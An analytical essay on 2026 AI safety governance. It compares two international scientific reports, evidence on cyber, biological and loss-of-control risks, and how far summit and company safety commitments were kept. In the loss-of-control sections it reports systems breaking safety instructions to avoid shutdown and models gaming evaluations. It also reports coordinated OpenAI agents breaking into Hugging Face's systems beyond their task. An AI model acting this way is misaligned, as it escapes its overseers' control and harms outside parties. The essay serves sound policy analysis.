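More than 30 writers produced the current Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it. A government can therefore object to a sentence but, unlike in a summit declaration, can't remove it.

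The list of nominating countries includes Mexico, New Zealand and every country that attended Bletchley except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Many Americans still took part as individual writers and advisers.

The 40 members of the UN Panel wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Secretary-General nominated them, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government. They had about three months, and met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Their report covers a much wider subject than the second edition by Bengio and colleagues, including languages, child safety, jobs and energy use. Bengio and colleagues dropped several such topics, partly to avoid duplicating the Panel's work, and kept to risks that arise from the most capable models.

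Neither group names the members who disagree or publishes their dissents, so a diplomat cannot tell how many members had doubts about a passage. Bengio and colleagues describe rival views ("some experts argue") and list the gaps in the evidence for each risk. The Panel's members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and don't expect each member to endorse every point.

The two reports are not independent, so a warning that appears in both is weaker confirmation than it seems. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the Panel are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims.

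### Cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. By then, one AI system had found 77% of the flaws planted in real software for a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion. But the researchers knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Models lost track of their place in long sequences, issued irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors. The researchers did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

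The Panel's members finished their report after Anthropic had announced Mythos, and their examples are more alarming. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The Panel took these examples from Anthropic and Mozilla, even though its members complain elsewhere that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, but outsiders can check a flaw once someone has repaired it.

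In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and newer models got further than older ones. The test is useful because it targets the weakness that Bengio and colleagues had described, that models have difficulty carrying out a long sequence of steps. The United Nations report favours tests like this, where a model has to act instead of answering questions, though few organisations have paid to build them.

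A simulation still can't show how often attacks would succeed against a real company, whose staff may notice an intruder and shut it out. It may also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have sometimes elicited more hacking ability from a model than its developer's tests had shown. The number of completed steps is also hard to translate into harm. A model that stalls at step 20 has not finished the attack, but a human attacker could take over from there, since most attackers who use AI still direct the work themselves.

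The governments at Bletchley named cybersecurity as a special concern in 2023, more than a year before most of this evidence existed. The New Delhi text, from the same month as the second Safety Report, has only half a sentence on security. The G7's Evian passage in June matched the evidence much more closely, but the G20's technology ministers left the subject out again in September.

### Biological weapons

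The evidence here is more mixed, as the Safety Report acknowledges. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a weapon. However, a model's test score doesn't show how much it would help a person in a laboratory. Researchers measure that with *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The report cites a recent one which found that AI substantially helped people with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, though they were small and used weaker models.

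A randomised trial published in February 2026 added to the doubts. It tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work and found no significant difference on its main measure. Because participants were assigned at random, differences in skill or motivation between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. The trial is good evidence that an AI model's high scores on virology questions don't necessarily mean it can make beginners competent in the laboratory.

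The trial found no significant difference, meaning that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance. AI may still have given a modest benefit, which can be hard to detect, especially if few people in either group succeed. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from the same advice, and about models released since. Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps people who already have skills or people who have none.

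Most studies must also use harmless substitutes for the real task. A researcher who tested whether AI helps people make an actual weapon could break national security laws or the treaty against biological weapons, and publishing the result might help someone make one. So some of the evidence governments most want is unlikely ever to become public.

The Panel's members list biological and chemical misuse among the subjects on which they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They write that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that nobody understands well how large the risk is. They consider only misuse by private actors because the General Assembly excluded military matters from their mandate. Ministers at Seoul had set nearly the same limit in 2024, so both texts leave out states, which have the laboratories and trained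 staff that beginners lack.

Specialised models may need attention sooner than chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI could cover such tools, but no later summit text mentions them specifically.

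### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In February 2026 they judged that current systems could not cause this, though the systems were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own. They were more worried about testing, because models had become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release.

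The Panel sounded more worried five months later. It wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking", that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that cases were accumulating where agents had not. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These passages are consistent with the Safety Report, because people may still be able to stop an agent that disobeys. But the Panel doesn't clearly distinguish between an agent that disobeys and one that nobody can stop, and it records no opposing view on the point.

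News coverage removed more of the nuance. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, summarised the finding as "no guarantees" that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Shein (2026) called the conclusion "startling" in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show how probable the harm is. A regulator can refuse to license a new aircraft because its maker hasn't proved that it is safe, without predicting that it will crash.

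The governments' texts had moved in the opposite direction. Control appeared in the texts from Bletchley and, in more detail, Seoul, but not in those from Paris and New Delhi. The chairs of the UN Dialogue also left it out of the areas of convergence in their summary.

### The agents that entered real systems

Less than two weeks after the Panel released its report, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of hacking abilities, and OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. According to METR's investigation, published in August 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion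 on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The incident is much better evidence about control than a laboratory test, because the agents harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. It also undermines the Safety Report's February finding that nobody had reported a complete AI cyberattack in the real world. But OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew what they were doing, so this wasn't loss of control in the Safety Report's strict sense. The incident shows that the agents cooperated in going far beyond the limits of their task, but they had been told to hack something, so it doesn't show that they would attack a company while doing ordinary office work.

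Earlier, in June, an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website, a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. That case makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as the result of one badly built test.

Officials reacted more strongly than their joint texts suggest. By late September, the European Commission's technology chief, China's internet regulator, and Britain, France and Russia at the Security Council had all spoken about rogue AI, accidents or human control. The United States and China had also announced their incident channel by then. Yet the G20 ministers' statement and the American and Chinese lists of summit results mention neither Hugging Face nor Medicare, and none describes what an agent would have to do for governments to consider it out of control.

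### Influence or coincidence?

A diplomatic text issued a few weeks after a scientific report may not draw on it at all. The New Delhi declaration is the clearest example. On 20 February 2026, Bengio and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the Safety Report at the summit, and Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a notable change since the first edition (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). Governments had settled nearly all of the declaration's wording ten days earlier.

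India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had also written a foreword to the report. He praised its practical approaches, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain level. Neither appears in the declaration his own government prepared. The foreword doesn't explain their absence, but it shows that the host government had heard of them.

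In a similar case a year earlier, Bengio presented the first Safety Report in Paris days before the summit there and said "proof is steadily appearing of additional risks, like biological attacks or cyberattacks", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The Paris statement covered neither risk, possibly in part because of the conditions that Washington reportedly set for the text.

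The evidence has had a documented influence in a few cases. Peter Kyle cited the first Safety Report's warning about risks from the models themselves when he explained the new name of Britain's testing institute. The G7 leaders at Evian said they made their requests because frontier models were advancing, though they did not cite a scientific report. France invited Hugging Face's co-founder to address the Security Council, which it is very unlikely to have done without the attack.

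It is harder to tell whether the incident channel follows the evidence. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have caused the dialogue. It may well have persuaded officials to add a channel for warnings, since it was the kind of event the channel is meant for, but neither government has said so.

Overall, the governments at Bletchley and Seoul described risks before there was much evidence for them, while later groups' statements have mostly lagged behind the evidence. This is clearest for loss of control, which governments described in detail in 2024, before the first serious incidents in 2026. On cyberattacks, the G7 has largely caught up. The evidence on biological risk, by contrast, never became conclusive. The Seoul ministers were careful to describe what a model *might* do, which was defensible in 2024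 and still is. By not mentioning biological risk, the governments in Paris and New Delhi treated an open question as settled.

### Should governments wait for proof?

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" when he launched the Panel's report, and argued that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say people will have in the outcome (UN News (2026)). The Panel's members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on limited evidence now or wait for better evidence that may come too late. The case for acting early is strongest in biology, because if the law prevents researchers from running the decisive experiment, proof may come only from an outbreak.

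Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase but give more weight to the danger of acting too soon, which can leave countries with rules that don't work or do harm. They warn that broad limits on hacking tools would also hold back the people who repair software, and that many biological tools that could be misused are valuable in medicine. The American order against Anthropic's models in June, for example, took them away from defenders too. Governments that raise the alarm too often may also be ignored when they have better evidence.

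Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh sensibly propose different responses to different kinds of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread fast, such as fraud, they would give priority to quick response and containment. They call for tests before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. Slow effects on work or education leave time to watch and adjust. By this standard, a government can ask for a model to be tested without knowing how likely an engineered pandemic is, because a test is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. It would need much better evidence to ban the model.

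Most summit declarations don't go as far as calling for tests. The harm that premature alarm can do is a good reason to avoid hasty bans and export orders, but a weak reason to avoid naming a danger in a non-binding text. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, governments can leave it out of the next declaration.

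## Have the promises been kept?

Governments can hardly break most of the promises they have endorsed since 2023, because commitments such as deepening cooperation have no deadline or test of whether they have been met. A few promises are more definite. The Seoul ministers' proposals on risk thresholds and the companies' safety frameworks were both due by the Paris summit, and the G7 asked for a way to monitor how developers apply its code of conduct.

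### The thresholds due in Paris

Ministers planned to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, according to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government called this work a first step towards global standards.

The Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration, the G7's Evian passage and the G20 technology ministers' statement contain no thresholds. The network of testing institutes has agreed on how to run evaluations but not on which results should stop a release. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, which would satisfy the wording, since ministers promised only an "ambition" to develop proposals. The thresholds in public use in 2026 serve other purposes or come from the companies. The EU's figure of 10^25 operations, for example, determines which models fall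 under its strictest rules, not when a developer must withhold one.

The ministers did better on their technical promises. The final version of the first International AI Safety Report came out before the Paris summit, as they had hoped. They had also planned to work together on testing guidelines, and the network published a guide in July 2026.

Thresholds may have been harder to set than ministers expected. Anthropic (2026) reported that its own were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't give it enough evidence to show that the risk was high. If a developer with full access to a model can't tell whether the model has crossed a threshold, 27 governments were unlikely to set a clear one in nine months. They could, however, have agreed on what to do in doubtful cases.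 Anthropic, for example, added the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The companies' main promise is easier to check, because a framework either exists or doesn't. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by February 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the following results.

| | Original 16 signatories | Joined later |
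|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | none |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Counts of the companies without a framework differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The difference is probably due to IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document covers only AI that runs on a user's own device. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had Mistral, the leading AI company in France, which hosted the Paris summit.

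Some of the 12 were also late. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and issued its final version that August.

### How reviewers graded the frameworks

A company could keep its promise to publish and still produce a poor framework. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, graded all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions, and each area counts for a quarter of the total.

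Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the reviewers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades. But a company could have scored 54% by copying the best provision any of its peers had written on each point.

A low grade doesn't by itself mean that a company broke its commitments, because companies at Seoul didn't promise to match the nuclear industry. The findings directly about the Seoul commitments are more useful.

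| What companies promised at Seoul | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| thresholds at which risk would be intolerable | every company scores below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can check |
| safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | measures against loss of control are the weakest, with a median of 6% |
| no development or release if safeguards fall short | most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause |
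| clear roles and responsibilities | ten of the 12 score at least 50% on how they decide to proceed with a model; eight score 0% for having an executive in charge of risk |

The first finding matters most because the companies had accepted at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether anyone had breached a threshold. If a company calls a risk "severe" without saying what counts as severe, nobody outside the company can make that assessment.

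The reviewers graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little scores badly. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also considers factors such as safety research, and gives Meta 5%, compared with 21% from SaferAI. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, although SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score. The reverse problem arises when a company promises more than it does. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits.

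### Weaker second versions

Two companies revised their frameworks while the SaferAI team was grading them, and both weakened some of their commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, it wrote only that it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications, and it dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the model's results caused the change.

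Google DeepMind had set one danger level at the point where a model could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the example and the dates and referred instead to "historical rates". This is harder for outsiders to check, since they could at least try to measure a doubling. The company also allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If every developer reasoned this way, standards could fall a little with each release without any one developer appearing responsible.

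The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and did publish its reasons at length. It removed a public commitment, in place since 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

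Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people had believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, whose clause on halting development has no such exception.

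Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused and its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic might also have been unable to meet some of the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

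Competition is a good reason not to make such a promise, but it was not new in 2026. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits once dangerous abilities appeared, but it now judges that this mostly didn't happen. Williams and Freund also see a drawback to the change, because stopping work would convince people that a company took the danger seriously, while releasing a model after publishing a report that calls the risk too high would not.

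Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and replaced the pledge with more disclosure. It now publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals it calls public but not binding. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came to think that an honest account of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't follow. They add that Anthropic still sets the goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review of the risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

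Later events complicate both judgements. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy, but less than two months later it withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. A company's written policy can therefore be a poor guide to its conduct, which in this case was more cautious.

### What companies reported under the Hiroshima code

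The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code for AI developers included no way to check whether they followed it. The following year, the G7 asked the OECD for ways to "monitor" how organisations applied the code, according to the UK Government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The resulting questionnaire, launched in February 2025, is voluntary and based on the code's eleven actions. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

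OECD pages put the first round at 19, 20 or 25 reports, perhaps because some arrived late. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu, according to an OECD press release reposted in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. Small advisory firms, research bodies and educational institutions also took part, although the code is meant for developers of advanced systems.

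The OECD found that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risk, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. Hersey also noted that organisations often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

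Self-reporting cannot show whether the answers are true or complete. A company that reports adversarial testing may have had fifty specialists attack its model for three months, or three employees for an afternoon. It may have started testing because of the code, or years before. The reports also cover only the developers that submit them. The OECD emphasises that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

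The reports still have some value, because a company that publishes a false statement runs a risk that a silent company does not. They also improve on the pledges that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor those pledges, and that two years later what the companies had done was still highly uncertain.

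The second version of the questionnaire is open to organisations that merely use or supply advanced AI, and the OECD has simplified it for smaller firms. This should bring in more reports, but it won't make the leading developers' reports easier to verify.

### The G7's 88 per cent

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto grades governments on their summit promises. Its analysts use public information to give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. They average the scores and convert the averages to percentages, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. A government that has only started work on a promise therefore gets 50% for it.

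van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments up to 1 June 2026. Two were explicitly about AI. Leaders had promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and to use AI to build secure and affordable energy systems. Both scored 88%, above the average of 80% for all 20. In each case six of the eight members (the group counts the EU as one) complied fully and two partly. Japan was one of the two both times, joined by the United States on small firms and by Britain on energy.

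Neither promise concerns frontier safety, so the 88% can't be used to judge whether the G7 is managing the dangers of advanced models. Two promises are also a small sample. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments at Kananaskis, of which just over 67%, or about 47, were on AI.

Vague promises can also score well on this scale. A promise to take actions that support biological diversity scored 100%. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, which a government can visibly fail to do. The requests leaders made at Evian in 2026 for more discussion and dialogue about frontier models should be easy to fulfil.

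### How a voluntary practice entered the law

Compliance is only one way a declaration can matter. It can also lead to new institutions, such as the network of testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul leaders' statement, or give lawmakers something to copy. Compliance with the Seoul commitments was mediocre, but they had considerable influence on law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the clearest case of summit commitments influencing regulation. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eight months later the Seoul signatories agreed to write their own. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the EU code, then in its second draft, had built on the summit commitments. Developers of models with systemic risk can now show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a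 framework that meets specified criteria. The drafters seem to have borrowed the idea of a company framework rather than the wording of the commitments. The duty to manage systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself, so the EU would have needed some guidance even without the Seoul summit.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Anthropic claims some credit for all three measures, and Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks served as a foundation for them.

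These cases support the view that voluntary statements help prepare binding rules. Companies try out a practice, outsiders find its faults, and lawmakers can then require a version known to be workable. Critics argue that pledges replace rules, because they let governments claim progress without legislating. Sunak did present the Bletchley process as something to do before regulating. But to show that a pledge had displaced a law, critics would need to identify a bill that a government dropped because companies had made such pledges. Domestic politics is a simpler explanation for both Britain's caution about AI regulation and Washington's hostility to it.

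The critics have a stronger argument about how the new laws work. If a state fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, their lawyers will prefer frameworks that are hard to break. A developer that writes "we may notify the authorities" complies whether or not it notifies them. California's law could therefore reward the vague wording that the SaferAI reviewers criticised, and it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's approach is less vulnerable to this problem because its code sets criteria for what a framework must contain. Anthropic now has a separate document for its legal duties, which leaves it free to revise its voluntary policy.

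### What would have happened anyway?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies before the Seoul summit, so it cannot have caused those three. The summit may have had more influence on the other nine frameworks. xAI's draft appeared in the month of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. But those nine companies could also see that EU rules were coming, and their customers and employees may have been asking about safety.

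Twelve of the 20 signatories have a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, two companies that never signed, do not. This is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because companies already willing to write a framework had the least reason not to sign.

It is also hard to tell whether the summits led to new institutions. The British government promoted the Bletchley summit and its own testing institute as parts of one policy, so neither clearly caused the other. In a memo, Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies. Some of them were well placed to know, but they were also arguing for the summits to continue.

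Hosts could make this question easier to answer next time by asking each company to publish, on the day it signs, a list of what it already does.
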